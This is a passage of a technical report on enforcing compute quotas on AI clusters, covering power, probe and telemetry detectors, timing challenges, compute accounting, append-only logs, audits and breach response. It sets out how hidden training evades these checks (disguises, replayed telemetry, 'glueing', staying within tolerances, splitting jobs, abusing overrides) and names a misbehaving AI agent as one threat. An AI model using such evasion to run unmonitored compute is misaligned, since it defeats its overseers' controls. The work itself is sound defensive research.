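The detector's biggest limitation for enforcing a quota is that many AI clusters are supposed to train models. On those clusters, it would find the declared run but could not easily separate a hidden one from it. Small runs can also go undetected, because the threshold allows for the four small training runs that the simulated clusters carried as permitted background, which together used 5% of peak power. On a cluster of 4,000 accelerators, 5% is 200 accelerators, or 146,000 accelerator-hours a month.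 The smallest main run in the tests took 20% of the load, and the detector always found it.

### A probe on each accelerator's cable

Measuring closer to the chip gives a much clearer signal. A Rogowski coil is a loop that clamps around a power cable and senses changes in the current without touching the wire. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put one on the supply cable of an NVIDIA H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. A classifier trained on these recordings distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen.

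Another 680 recordings captured training disguised in four ways. For each disguise, the classifier learned only from the other three and was then tested on the one left out. It caught at least 99% of training under three of the disguises and 48% to 88% under the fourth. Adding a rule that detects when the model's parameters change raised detection for the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises reduced the operator's training speed by 28% to 69%.

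A verifier can't anticipate every way to disguise a workload, so *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) uses a detector that learns only what the declared work looks like and flags anything else. On an H200 declared to be idle or serving a language model, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among the declared work. The shortest episode lasted 5.1 seconds, and the median delay before the alarm was 3 seconds. The operator in this test did not adapt to the detector.

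The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 4,000 accelerators would produce about 450 false alarms an hour, although one event is a poor basis for an estimate. At the roughly 200,000 samples a second that Kimpson used, with two bytes per sample, 4,000 probes would also produce 1.6 GB of data a second. A small processor beside each probe could analyse the samples, but the issuer would then have to protect those processors too.

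The method's reliability depends on its reference recording, which the verifier makes on the operator's own machine. If the recording omits an entire kind of permitted work, the detector usually raises alarms constantly, so the verifier can see that something is wrong. But if undeclared training runs during even a small part of the recording, the detector can miss hidden training and still behave normally on declared work.

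The verifier can test a detector by running known training and checking that the detector flags it. In one case, this test would have exposed a faulty detector, which flagged only 0.17% of the known training instead of 100%. In another, the test would not have exposed the fault, because the detector still flagged ordinary training but missed a hidden form of it. It would be better for the issuer to make the recording itself, on a freshly reset machine, before the cluster's operators have access.

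### How much work a power meter can rule out

A quota limits the amount of compute, so one might hope to read the total directly from the energy bill. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out why this gives a weak limit. The energy used by one arithmetic operation is not fixed. On an NVIDIA A100, a 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, mainly depending on the numbers involved. A verifier who sees only the total has to allow for the higher figure, and an operator whose declared work costs less has energy to spare:

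hidden operations ≤ (spread in energy per declared operation × declared operations + uncertainty in idle energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. In the worst case, with declared work occupying the accelerator 42% of the time, the meter can't rule out hidden operations equal to 1.16 times the accelerator's full 16-bit capacity over the period. The figure can exceed 1 because 8-bit operations run twice as fast as 16-bit ones at peak.

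That is an upper limit, which real schedules might never reach. But Kimpson and colleagues also ran pairs of jobs that used the same energy, and the dishonest job hid work equal to up to 41% of capacity. Over a 730-hour month, that is about 300 hours of one accelerator at full speed.

The limit falls to 5.9% of capacity, or 43 hours a month, if the verifier repeats the declared work on its own hardware at the same clock speed and the hidden work resembles the language-model calculations that the team measured. No method of checking the clock speed from outside is ready for use. All the measurements come from one type of accelerator and its built-in energy counter, so an external meter might do worse.

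Power measurements are much more useful when an accelerator should be idle. The A100s drew between 63 and 96 watts when idle and about 370 watts under full load. With no declared work, the only uncertainty left in the formula is the idle power, which could hide language-model calculations amounting to about 5% of capacity. Multiplying zeros takes the least power, so hidden operations of that kind could use up to 26%. A power meter can therefore show that somebody is using an accelerator without a lease, which is nearly all that enforcing a quota on reserved hours requires.

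### Telemetry collected through the host

Telemetry here means the readings an accelerator reports about itself. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine of them, covering power draw, temperature, utilization, memory use, clock speeds, and traffic to and from the host. NVIDIA's management software supplies these readings once a second without slowing the workload. None of them reveals a model's weights or data.

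The researchers recorded 1,404 runs, about 117 accelerator-hours, on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. They then used a classifier that combines the votes of 400 decision trees to detect whether each 30-second window contained training. It was right 98.2% of the time and nearly as accurate with five-second windows. About 3% of windows without training triggered a false alarm. If that rate applied evenly across 4,000 accelerators running inference, the classifier would produce about 14,700 false flags an hour, so a working system would have to wait for several flags in a row before raising an alarm.

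The tests on unfamiliar work are more informative. When the classifier had not been trained on a particular ordinary workload, its average accuracy was 97.6%. On GPU types left out of its training, it was at least 99.4% accurate for each type.

Rahman and Tajdari then ran five rounds in which they disguised training runs and retrained the classifier to detect them. On 20 kinds of disguise it had not seen, the classifier's accuracy averaged 92.2%, but it was below 90% on five of them. Disguised training spread over several accelerators was easiest to detect, with accuracy of 99.6% or more. Accuracy was lowest, at 43% to 87%, against operators who had studied the classifier's internal workings. Before retraining, one such operator evaded it up to 94% of the time, so a quota issuer should keep the classifier secret and replace it if it leaks.

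Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as reading it in inference, so an operator who disguises training as inference has to do less training. The speed losses that Gargiulo and Kulp measured on the H200 support this.

The results assume honest readings, but the host collects them, so its administrator could invent the numbers or replay a recording of permitted work. Improving the classifier would not help. The readings can still be trusted at level 1, or when a customer rents accelerators from an honest cloud provider. From level 2 up, telemetry can't serve as a backup check on a meter on the same host.

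Rahman and Tajdari propose fixing this with mostly the same protections a meter inside the accelerator needs, plus a verified start-up of the monitoring software. A check built on these protections would rely on the same accelerator firmware as that meter.

A cheaper improvement is to compare telemetry with an outside measurement. The team checked reported power against a smart plug at the wall for 49 workloads on a desktop computer. An issuer could do the same with a separately managed meter on each rack. This would expose a host that reported an idle accelerator while the rack drew 300 extra watts, but not one that replayed telemetry chosen to match the real power draw.

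### Tasks that reveal whether an accelerator is busy

If no reading from the machine is reliable, a verifier can still give the accelerator a task and time the answer. A busy accelerator should answer more slowly. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, consider four cases:

- The verifier trusts neither the host nor the accelerator.
- It trusts only a protected area of the host's processor, which can issue tasks and log the answers.
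- The host and accelerator both run in confidential-computing mode.
- It trusts the host, for instance a locked-down machine, but not the accelerator.

Most of the work addresses the hardest case, in which nothing is trusted. None of the four exactly matches levels 2 and 3, where the host is compromised but the accelerator's firmware is sound. A method that works in the hardest case would also work at those levels.

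The four tasks below load different parts of the chip. As in remote attestation, each contains fresh random numbers.

| Task | What the accelerator does | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | Tries inputs until one gives a result below a target | Competition for memory and general-purpose cores |
| Chained calculation | Repeats a step that needs the previous step's result | Competition for general-purpose cores |
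| Matrix puzzle | Multiplies large matrices until one result meets a target | Competition for the matrix units that language models use |
| Memory test | Scrambles a large block of data that should already be in its memory | A program that has pushed the block out |

On both an H100 and an older NVIDIA chip, the T4, running a language model at the same time slowed the puzzles, and larger models generally slowed them more. But the times for the hash and matrix puzzles vary widely by chance, so a single time is weak evidence of a slowdown. With a 1% false alarm rate and a 90% chance of detection, the usual statistics for such waiting times imply that it would take about 26 puzzles to detect that an accelerator has slowed to half speed, and about 1,400 to detect a 10% slowdown. The chained calculation's times vary much less, so it should need fewer runs.

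In the memory test, the verifier stores 60 GB of random data in an H100's memory. At unpredictable times, on average once a minute and at most two minutes apart, it requests a result that depends on the data. The answer took over 350 milliseconds longer if the data had moved to the host's memory, and this gap was obvious in 550 trials. A language model with 72 billion parameters did not fit beside the data and caused a visible delay.

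The memory test keeps 60 GB of the H100's 80 GB occupied, leaving only about 20 GB free. A hidden job that fits into 20 GB would go undetected, and most honest users would find the restriction intolerable. The test is therefore best suited to accelerators without a lease, which have no legitimate work to disrupt. The puzzles leave more memory free, but running them continuously raises power draw and noticeably slows declared work.

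The network and the host can delay an answer but can't make the chip faster. A dishonest host that interferes can therefore only make its accelerator look busier, so interference can't hide use. The verifier must still rule out help from another chip. Monfared and colleagues can identify the model of GPU that answered but not the individual GPU, and they consider an answer from an identical GPU acceptable. It isn't acceptable for a quota, because an idle accelerator could answer for a busy one. An issuer could challenge every listed accelerator at the same moment, but a spare missing from the list could still answer.

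The study does not report false-alarm or miss rates and leaves the choice of thresholds to future work. It also did not test operators who adapt to the challenges, so we can't compare the challenges with the power and telemetry checks on the share of hidden use caught or how difficult hiding is. The challenges are a plausible signal of activity, but nobody has yet turned them into a working check.

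### The methods side by side

The table lists the two forms of power measurement separately because their results differ so much. The entries on smallest use describe what the tests covered and are not guaranteed limits.

| Method | What the issuer must trust | What it detects | Delay | Smallest detectable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter on the building | The meter, and a threshold that suits the facility | Only synchronized training | Ten minutes at best, and over a day for some hidden runs | 20% of the load in simulation |
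| Current probe on each accelerator | The probe and the reference recording | Work unlike the declared work, mainly tested on training | About 3 seconds | About 5 seconds of training on one accelerator |
| Telemetry classifier | The host's software and the accelerator's firmware | Only training | One window of 5 to 30 seconds, longer if it waits for repeated flags | One window on one accelerator, with 43% to 87% accuracy against the best disguises |
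| Timing and memory challenges | The verifier's clock, and that the right chip answers | Any use that competes for the same circuits or memory | Up to two minutes for the memory test, longer for the puzzles | Not established; the memory test misses jobs under about 20 GB |

The "only training" entries matter because inference can also exceed a quota. Suppose a team has leases to serve a model on 100 accelerators but runs it on 300, an excess of 146,000 accelerator-hours a month. The building's power meter correctly shows no training pattern, and the telemetry classifier correctly reports no training. A probe trained on the declared work would not flag the excess either, because the extra work is of the same kind.

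The excess would show up as activity on 200 accelerators that have no lease, either as power draw well above idle or as slow answers to a challenge. The classifier that Gargiulo and Kulp trained would also help, because it labels inference separately from non-AI work and idle chips. An issuer could compare those labels with the list of current leases to see which accelerators are in use without permission. To find the size of the overrun, the issuer would have to add such readings into a balance for the whole cluster.

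## Comparing recorded use with allocated use

Leases, meters and power sensors each produce their own figures. The issuer can check whether they agree by drawing up a balance, much as a bookkeeper compares a ledger with a bank statement. Each accelerator-hour that the cluster could have supplied goes into one of three classes:

possible compute = allocated and used + idle + unexplained remainder

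An hour counts as allocated and used if a valid lease covered it and the accelerator was doing work. It counts as idle if the accelerator was unused or broken, even if somebody held a lease for that hour. All other hours go in the remainder, including hours of work without a valid lease and hours with missing or contradictory records.

The last two columns of the table are an inference from how each figure reaches the issuer.

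| Figure | Source | Who could falsify it | What a cheat would do to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible compute | The inventory of accelerators, multiplied by the hours in the period | Whoever edits the inventory (level 3), or an organisation that hides machines (level 5) | Lower it |
| Allocated and used | The issuer's leases, matched with the meters' counts | For leases, a thief with the issuer's key; for counts, whoever controls the host, scheduler or firmware behind the meter (levels 2 to 4) | Raise it |
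| Idle | Power readings, telemetry and repair records | A host's administrator for telemetry (level 2), and whoever runs the power meters or the repair log | Raise it |
| Unexplained remainder | Subtraction | Nobody directly | Shrink it by changing the other three |

A cluster of 10,000 accelerators can supply 7.2 million accelerator-hours in a 30-day month. If leases and meters account for 6,000,000 of them, and power readings show that accelerators were idle for another 1,056,000, then 144,000 hours, or 2%, are unexplained. An operator could hide this gap by deleting 200 accelerators from the inventory, because the remaining 9,800 supply exactly 7,056,000 hours. The issuer therefore needs its own count of the accelerators, from purchase records or an inspection.

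The operator could also invent 144,000 hours of declared work. These hours would count against the quota, so this is harder for a team that has nearly used up its allocation. An operator under a quota normally wants recorded use to be low, but one hiding a job wants it to be high.

### Compute accounting

Even if recorded hours match allocated hours exactly, the comparison would not reveal undeclared work that shares an accelerator with declared work, since the lease covers the hour either way. Compute accounting addresses this by checking whether the declared work was large enough to fill the hours.

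*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) outlines the procedure. A data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, and a verifier checks the registry, partly by re-running some of the work. The data centre then has to show that too few unverified hours remain for a violation. Scher and Thiergart call this last step non-trivial and refer to work then in preparation by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). That RAND working paper has not been formally peer reviewed, and it is about rival states checking each other's data centres.

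Baker and colleagues put the sensors outside the chips because they doubt that the security features inside current chips would hold. They describe three ways to compare total use with declared use.

| Approach | Total use | Use that the declared work explains |
|---|---|---|
| Assume efficient work | Hours in which accelerators were active | Declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × best achievable utilization) |
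| Convert power into operations | Operations estimated from power and other readings | Declared operations × the allowed amount of repetition |
| Match physical signatures | Hours in which accelerators were active | Hours whose power or traffic pattern fits the declared work |

All three need a trustworthy figure for the declared work. The verifier can calculate the number of operations from the model, data and code, or count them while re-running parts of a job.

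Inspectors need the least equipment if they assume that accelerators worked efficiently whenever they were active. An electricity meter on the power unit that feeds each server shows when its accelerators were active. Inspectors would still have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators.

Converting power readings into operation counts is harder, since the energy per operation on an A100 can vary by a factor of two. The same reading may fit one amount of training or a different amount of inference, which lets an operator underreport work. Suppose one server's reading fits either 100 units of training or 200 of inference, and a second server's fits either 200 of training or 100 of inference. The operator could do 200 units of inference on the first and 200 of training on the second, but declare 100 of training on the first and 100 of inference on the second. Each declaration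 would fit its power reading, yet half the work would be undeclared. Baker and colleagues would have the verifier reject combinations of declarations that imply so much wasted capacity.

To check physical signatures, the verifier has to know what pattern a declared job should produce. It can find out by running the job on similar hardware or modeling it in software. An operator might fit a job into fewer hours while keeping its pattern, and Baker and colleagues leave open how difficult that would be.

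### Work that the accelerator repeats

Training has a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions, and a backward pass, which computes how to change the model's parameters. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so training software often discards some and recomputes them when needed. The accelerator then performs more operations than the declared calculation requires.

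Training on a token takes six operations per parameter, about two of them in the forward pass. Software that repeats the whole forward pass performs eight operations per parameter for a declared job that needs six.

This causes trouble when the verifier estimates operations from power use. If the verifier doesn't allow for repetition, a quarter of an honest team's operations will look undeclared. If it allows eight measured operations for every six declared, an operator with enough memory to avoid the repetition can use the allowance for hidden work, up to a quarter of the measured total.

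Baker and colleagues suggest that operators agree to a cap on repetition. A cap of zero would close the gap but make training considerably less efficient. The method suits inference better, because inference has no backward pass and normally repeats nothing.

### Utilization that differs from the declared figure

The other difficulty affects a verifier who counts hours and assumes efficient work. According to Baker and colleagues, a job can reach anywhere from under 1% to around 90% of peak speed, depending on the type of work, the hardware and the software.

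Suppose a training job reserves 1,000 accelerators for 30 days, or 720,000 accelerator-hours, and runs at 40% of peak. If the verifier assumes that a competent team would reach 50%, it will calculate that the declared operations needed only 576,000 hours. The other 144,000 hours will look like hidden work, even though the team was only less efficient than the verifier assumed.

The opposite error is worse. If the verifier accepts 40% and the operator secretly reaches 50%, the job needs only 576,000 hours, and the operator can use the other 144,000 for something else. A single job on a tenth of the 10,000-accelerator cluster would then free up as many hours as the cluster's 2% remainder.

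The verifier should therefore assume a utilization at the high end of what comparable jobs achieve, and accept some false alarms. Baker and colleagues propose helping slower operators reach the assumed figure. The operators might pay for this help, since it would lower their power bills and amount to sharing technology. Baker and colleagues would also combine the hour count with physical signatures, because a trick that speeds up a job may change its power pattern.

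An operator could also declare a program full of calculations that have no effect and then skip them. Both the declared operations and the apparent utilization would then be too high. Baker and colleagues consider this harder to detect than duplicate declarations, which the verifier can find by comparing jobs.

### What a 2% remainder can hide

Recorded use will never match allocated use exactly. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's finding that Llama 3 training speed varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day, probably because of temperature. An issuer therefore has to tolerate some discrepancy, and anyone who knows the tolerance can keep unauthorized use below it.

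A tolerance of 2% on the example cluster permits 144,000 hidden accelerator-hours a month, equal to 200 accelerators running all the time. H100-class chips running at 40% of peak could perform about 2 × 10²³ operations in those hours, enough to train the European Commission's example model nearly three times.

This is acceptable for Baker and colleagues' purpose, which is to catch the use of thousands of chips over several months. They say that small deployments could hide in the error margins of outside sensors. But 200 accelerators would be a serious loss for a company worried about a thief or a misbehaving AI agent.

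Smaller balances, each covering one host or one hour, make the hidden job easier to detect. If the job occupies the same 25 hosts all month, a balance for each host shows 25 hosts with all their time unexplained. An operator could instead use all 10,000 accelerators for 29 minutes a day, which would leave only 2% of each host's time unexplained but would stand out in an hourly balance. To pass both checks, the operator has to use a small share of every accelerator in every hour, and few large jobs run well that way.

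Adding up several months also helps, because honest errors partly cancel while theft accumulates. If the honest remainder averages zero and typically strays by 2 percentage points from month to month, its 12-month average typically strays by about 0.6 points. A steady 2% remainder would then be hard to explain as chance. A badly calibrated power meter would also produce a steady error, so the issuer should check the meters before accusing anybody.

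### Logs that operators cannot rewrite

All of these comparisons use past records, and an operator who expects a discrepancy may try to edit them. The issuer can guard against this with an append-only log, which accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones undetected.

A common way to build a tamper-evident log is to include in each entry a cryptographic fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone changes entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. This doesn't protect a log kept entirely in the cluster, because an operator can recalculate every later fingerprint in moments. The log, or at least its latest fingerprint, has to be stored outside the cluster.

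If the cluster sends the issuer a 32-byte fingerprint every minute, an operator can rewrite at most the last minute of history. A month of fingerprints takes up about 1.4 MB. An organisation that wants to keep its work confidential can leave the detailed records in the cluster, provided that the issuer counts a missing record as a failed check.

The fingerprints can also form a tree, in which each one covers the two below it and the top one covers them all. An issuer that holds the top fingerprint can check any one of a million records with 20 more fingerprints, or 640 bytes. Cankaya suggests in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that network taps could sign such summaries, so that the operator cannot drop fingerprints on their way to the verifier without being detected.

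Entries also need consecutive numbers and a fixed schedule so that gaps are obvious. A guarantee processor like the one Petrie and colleagues propose could supply signed entries and total them across many devices without disclosing each device's details.

An append-only log's fingerprints can show whether entries were changed after they were recorded, but not whether they were true. If an operator records invented work from the start, the log will always match its fingerprints.

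### Re-running a random sample

The issuer can find invented work by repeating some of the recorded jobs. The operator first commits to the records by sending their fingerprints. The issuer then chooses at random which jobs to check, and the operator must supply the matching inputs, settings and results. The operator has to commit first because, if it knew the sample beforehand, it could prepare honest records for those jobs alone. The issuer repeats the work on hardware that the cluster's operators do not run, then compares the results.

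If a share *p* of the records is false and the issuer checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 2% of records are false, 200 checks have a 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%, chance of finding at least one. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the cluster, so larger clusters can be audited by checking a smaller share of their records. Rarer cheating needs more checks. According to Cankaya's table, it takes about 3,000 checks to have a 95% chance of detecting cheating when 0.1% of records are false.

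The formula assumes that the issuer picks records independently and that re-running a false record always exposes it. If re-running exposes only half of the false records, the chance of detection falls from 98% to 87%. Honest records can also fail to reproduce. If 1% of them failed, a sample of 200 honest records would contain two failures on average, so a single failure would be weak evidence of a false record.

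The issuer also has to decide whether to sample jobs or accelerator-hours. Suppose the operator covers the 144,000 hidden hours with one invented job among 10,000 recorded jobs. A random sample of 200 jobs would include the invented job only 2% of the time. If the issuer samples 200 random accelerator-hours from the 6,144,000 in the log, at least one would fall in the invented job 99% of the time.

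Re-running one accelerator-hour of work takes little compute if the work divides neatly. For training, Baker and colleagues describe repeating the stretch between two neighbouring checkpoints. On a job with 1,000 accelerators and hourly checkpoints, each check uses 1,000 accelerator-hours, so 200 checks would use 200,000 accelerator-hours, or 2.8% of the example cluster's monthly capacity. Audits of large training jobs therefore need shorter stretches or smaller samples.

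Getting the same answer twice is harder than it sounds. Computers round fractions slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, and that order depends on the hardware and software. Cankaya argues that exact repetition of inference is possible if the operator records five things:

- the accelerator model
- the exact model weights
- how the work was split among accelerators
- the software versions
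- the number of requests processed together at each step

Only the last changes from moment to moment, and it is a single number. Cankaya's evidence comes from an emulator not yet optimised for speed.

An operator can also try to create false records that still match when the work is re-run. Baker and colleagues mention "glueing", in which the operator presents stretches of different training runs as one continuous run. Each stretch reproduces correctly and only the joins are false, so re-running a random sample will probably miss them. The remedy is to run a test that needs little compute on every stretch, such as checking whether the model's parameters jump abruptly. The operator can also write training code that copies in parameters prepared beforehand. Both tricks are harder if the starting parameters and the order of training data are random and the operator cannot choose them. Researchers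 have done only limited testing of these defences, and a random data order does not work for methods that generate training data during the run.

Like recomputation by a guarantee processor, an audit tests only declared work, so finding a job that nobody logged still depends on the balance.

### Combining traffic records with re-running

Cankaya describes a complete system for rival states that distrust each other's chips. It is a working draft from MIRI that invites corrections, and nobody has built it. It builds on the fingerprinting scheme from the section on network traffic, and adds a way to link fingerprints to jobs and a place to re-run those jobs:

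1. Both sides store the fingerprints and note for themselves when each one arrived, because a timestamp from the network tap could carry a hidden message.
2. The operator writes a manifest that links stretches of fingerprints to particular jobs.
3. When the verifier picks fingerprints to check, sometimes long after the event, the operator loads the matching data into an isolated room inside its own data centre. The room holds three small clusters from separate suppliers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party.
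4. Each cluster checks the data against the fingerprints, rebuilds the job from it and re-runs it.
5. If the three clusters agree, a short result leaves the room, and both sides see it.

Re-running the computation requires fast AI chips, which are too complex for either side to trust fully. In Cankaya's design, a small, simple device therefore manages them. It gives the chips the inputs but withholds the operator's declared result, so a compromised chip cannot just copy it.

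The system distinguishes three failures. If the data is missing or does not match its fingerprint, the operator has failed the check. If the re-run gives a different result, the cause could be a false record or a technical fault, and somebody has to investigate. If the three clusters disagree, no result leaves the room. A malicious cluster could signal one bit with each deliberate disagreement, so the two sides would agree in advance on how many disagreements to tolerate.

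Cankaya doubts that totals, such as the number of training operations, would be enough to stop covert AI development, because they reveal little about what the work was for. This is the main difference between the draft's approach and compute accounting, since checking a quota requires only the total. That total must be complete, though, and the traffic records miss any job that sends nothing out. The draft lists resource accounting as a supporting measure and leaves the details for a later version.

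A company that limits its own operators could use a much simpler version, because most of the complexity protects the operator's secrets from a foreign verifier. If the quota issuer belongs to the same company, it could keep the fingerprints, the random choice and the separate hardware, and leave out the sealed room and the third party. This is an inference, and it assumes that the issuer's staff are allowed to see the work they audit.

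### One job split into many

Reconciliation can succeed for every account and still miss a large job divided among several of them. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare this with splitting a bank deposit to stay below a reporting limit. They are concerned about a developer who uses several cloud accounts or providers to avoid rules on large training runs. The developer could run the parts one after another, each continuing from the last, or run them side by side and exchange updates. The developer could also disguise training as something else.

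Seferis and Fist's method has two stages. The first compares each job with thresholds for its total operations, its speed and the traffic between its hosts. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above one or two counts as possible training. For rules that apply at 10²⁶ operations, they suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ at this stage, to allow for training runs that are split into smaller jobs.

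The second stage adds up the jobs flagged for one customer within each time period, including jobs that ran in sequence and parallel jobs that exchanged enough data. An inspector follows up if the combined operations or the combined speed is too high. The speed limit is low enough that staying under it would stretch a leading training run to three or four years, by which time the model would be out of date. For a run of 10²⁶ operations over three years, the limit would equal the full speed of about 1,060 accelerators that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second.

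Disguising a job does not help an operator much, because the operator can add fake activity but cannot remove the computation the job needs. Seferis and Fist concede one failure case, training whose parts exchange almost no data. The experiments they cite cut communication about 500-fold, but used only four groups of eight accelerators and models of up to a billion parameters.

The method as written seems to have a related gap, because its second stage adds up only the jobs that the first stage flagged. A server with eight accelerators, running at full speed for 100 days and exchanging no data with other hosts, performs about 7 × 10²² operations and stays below all three thresholds. About 1,450 such servers would together perform 10²⁶ operations, and the second stage would never count them. Nobody has shown that a leading model can be trained this way, but a lower first threshold would be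 a sensible precaution.

The paper offers arguments but no experiments. It also relies on cloud providers to keep honest records, check their customers' identities and share reports with each other or a regulator. Someone with ten stolen identities would look like ten customers, and a dishonest provider could leave jobs out.

A team can avoid a rule based on job size by splitting a large job into smaller ones. If jobs above 10,000 accelerator-hours need approval, the team can submit ten jobs of 9,900 accelerator-hours each. The issuer can counter this by adding up the hours of jobs that share data or continue from each other's checkpoints. Splitting does not defeat a simple quota, because the hours still add up in the issuer's ledger.

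Hidden work can also be spread over several sites. A 2% tolerance on each of five clusters of 10,000 accelerators could hide 720,000 accelerator-hours a month, equivalent to 1,000 accelerators running continuously. An issuer responsible for all five should add up their unexplained use and look for traffic between hosts at different sites that both have some.

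## Responding to a breach and testing the system

When a balance does not add up, or a power meter shows work on an accelerator that has no lease, responders have to act before they know the cause. A delay gives a thief more compute, but a drastic response to a false alarm can destroy an honest team's work. The response should therefore begin with steps that are easy to reverse.

### Six steps, from a warning to isolation

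No published design seems to set out such a sequence for compute quotas, so the table is a proposal. Its figures assume an honest job on 1,000 accelerators that saves a checkpoint every hour, taking two minutes each time.

| Step | What the honest job loses | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the holder | Nothing | Any check, automatically |
| Refuse new leases | Nothing already computed, but the team's next jobs wait | The issuer's automated system, for up to an hour |
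| Throttle to a tenth of full speed | 900 accelerator-hours of output per hour | The automated system on two independent signals, or the issuer's person on call |
| Checkpoint and pause | About 33 accelerator-hours for saving, plus the delay | The automated system on two independent signals, or the person on call |
| Terminate | 500 accelerator-hours on average, 1,000 at most | The person on call and a second approver |
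| Isolate the host | The same as termination, plus 192 accelerator-hours for each day the host is out of service | Security staff who do not administer the hosts |

An issuer that refuses new leases must keep renewing the ten-minute leases of running jobs, or those jobs will end within minutes. Commercial AI services already use mild refusals. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), AWS, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish their customers' limits, reject excess requests with an error message and ask the customer to try again later.

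Throttling a training job can waste more accelerator time than pausing it, because a paused job frees its accelerators for other teams. Slowing a single host also slows the whole job, since every step waits for the slowest host. Throttling makes more sense for a customer-facing service that must stay available.

Terminating a job erases the accelerators' memory, which investigators may want to examine. Disconnecting a host from the network but leaving it powered on preserves that memory, though it interrupts every job that uses the host.

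If the issuer has to choose among several jobs, it could start with what *DeepShare* calls best-effort jobs. These run on spare capacity without counting against a team's quota, and the scheduler may take the accelerators back at any time. *Enhancing OLAP Resilience at LinkedIn* (2026) describes a stepped rule in LinkedIn's database query system, which kills the most demanding query when memory use reaches a threshold such as 96%, and all queries at 99%.

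A drastic remedy can also make things worse. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* describes a YouTube outage in which a risky attempt to shed load caused a cascading failure. It recommends matching the risk of the remedy to the severity of the incident.

Orders to throttle, pause or terminate usually pass through software on the host, so a hostile administrator (level 2) can ignore them. The issuer can instead let the leases expire, which works if the accelerator or a DPU checks them, or ask the network staff to disconnect the host. The six steps apply when suspicion arises while a lease is still valid.

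### False alarms at 2,000 runs a day

Suppose a cluster starts 2,000 runs a day and a check wrongly flags 0.1% of them. That makes two false alarms a day, or about 60 a month. If one real breach occurs each month and the check catches 90% of breaches, only about 1.5% of its alarms are real.

The 0.1% false-alarm rate has to apply to a whole run. If the check tests a run in 100 separate time windows and each window has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 9.5% of honest runs will trigger at least one, which is about 190 runs a day on this cluster.

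The probability of a breach that justifies action by the issuer depends on the loss from each kind of mistake. Suppose a person needs an hour to review an alarm on the 1,000-accelerator job, and other jobs can use any accelerators it frees. A thief allowed to continue for that hour would take 1,000 accelerator-hours. Wrongly terminating an honest job would lose 500 on average, so termination is justified only if the probability of a real breach is above one in three. Wrongly pausing it would lose 33, so pausing is justified above about 3%. These losses are proportional to job size, so the thresholds are the same for small jobs. They would be lower if the intruder might also be stealing a model's weights.

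A single alarm means only a 1.5% chance of a breach, which doesn't justify either step. The table shows what happens if the issuer waits for a second signal that also catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 0.1% of runs.

| Rule | False alarms a month | Real breaches caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 60 | 90% | 1.5% |
| Two independent signals | 0.06 | 81% | 93% |
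| Two signals, where 10% of the first check's false alarms also trip the second | 6 | 81% | 12% |
| Two signals, where 50% of the first check's false alarms also trip the second | 30 | 81% | 2.6% |

If the two checks raise false alarms independently, the issuer could safely terminate a job that trips both. If they share 10% of their false alarms, the issuer should pause the job and investigate. If they share half, a second alarm adds little evidence.

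Harmless events can easily trip two checks at once. A power classifier and a telemetry classifier may both flag a new kind of training job. If somebody forgets to add a new rack to the inventory, every check that uses the inventory will flag that rack. An attacker could also deliberately set off two alarms at once, for example by running work on a rival team's hosts to get that team's jobs stopped.

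Waiting for two signals also helps an intruder, who then needs to defeat only one of them. The issuer should not require a second signal when the first is very unlikely to be due to chance. For example, a lease with an invalid signature should be rejected at once, and someone should immediately inspect in person any accelerator running at full power without a lease.

Wrongly stopping 60 average-sized runs a month would waste at most 0.1% of the cluster's compute. The false alarms would probably do more harm by weakening the quota, because teams that lose two runs a day will demand exemptions or ask managers to turn the check off.

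### Why a quota needs an emergency override

A fault in the quota system can do more damage than a thief. Google Cloud's Service Control handles authorization, policy and quotas for every API request to Google Cloud, according to ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud outage analysis June 12 2025* (2025). On June 12, 2025, somebody added a policy with blank fields to Service Control's database. The database copied the policy worldwide within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region.

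According to Google's incident report, which Ventrata reproduced on its status page, Google's engineers identified the cause within ten minutes and prepared a "red button" to disable the faulty check. Google also promised to make the check fail open. On a compromised cluster, that change would let an operator remove the quota by crashing the check.

A quota that fails closed needs an emergency override, but the override can become the easiest way around the quota, because a thief who can obtain one does not need to forge a lease or alter a meter. An operator could also cause the emergency by blocking the issuer's messages, then use the override to run unlimited work.

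*How Google protects its production services*, updated in June 2026, describes the usual safeguards. Google requires a second authorized person to approve access to production services. For sufficiently sensitive services, the request must also cite an ongoing emergency. Access typically lasts less than a day. For the most sensitive roles, Google manually audits every grant, partly to learn why staff needed the access so that engineers can remove the need.

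Google allows one exception to the two-person rule. If its staff are locked out of the normal systems, one person can log in to a machine alone, using keys that Google keeps offline on tamper-resistant hardware. The system records the whole session. This account of the controls comes from Google, which gives no figures on how often staff use or misuse them.

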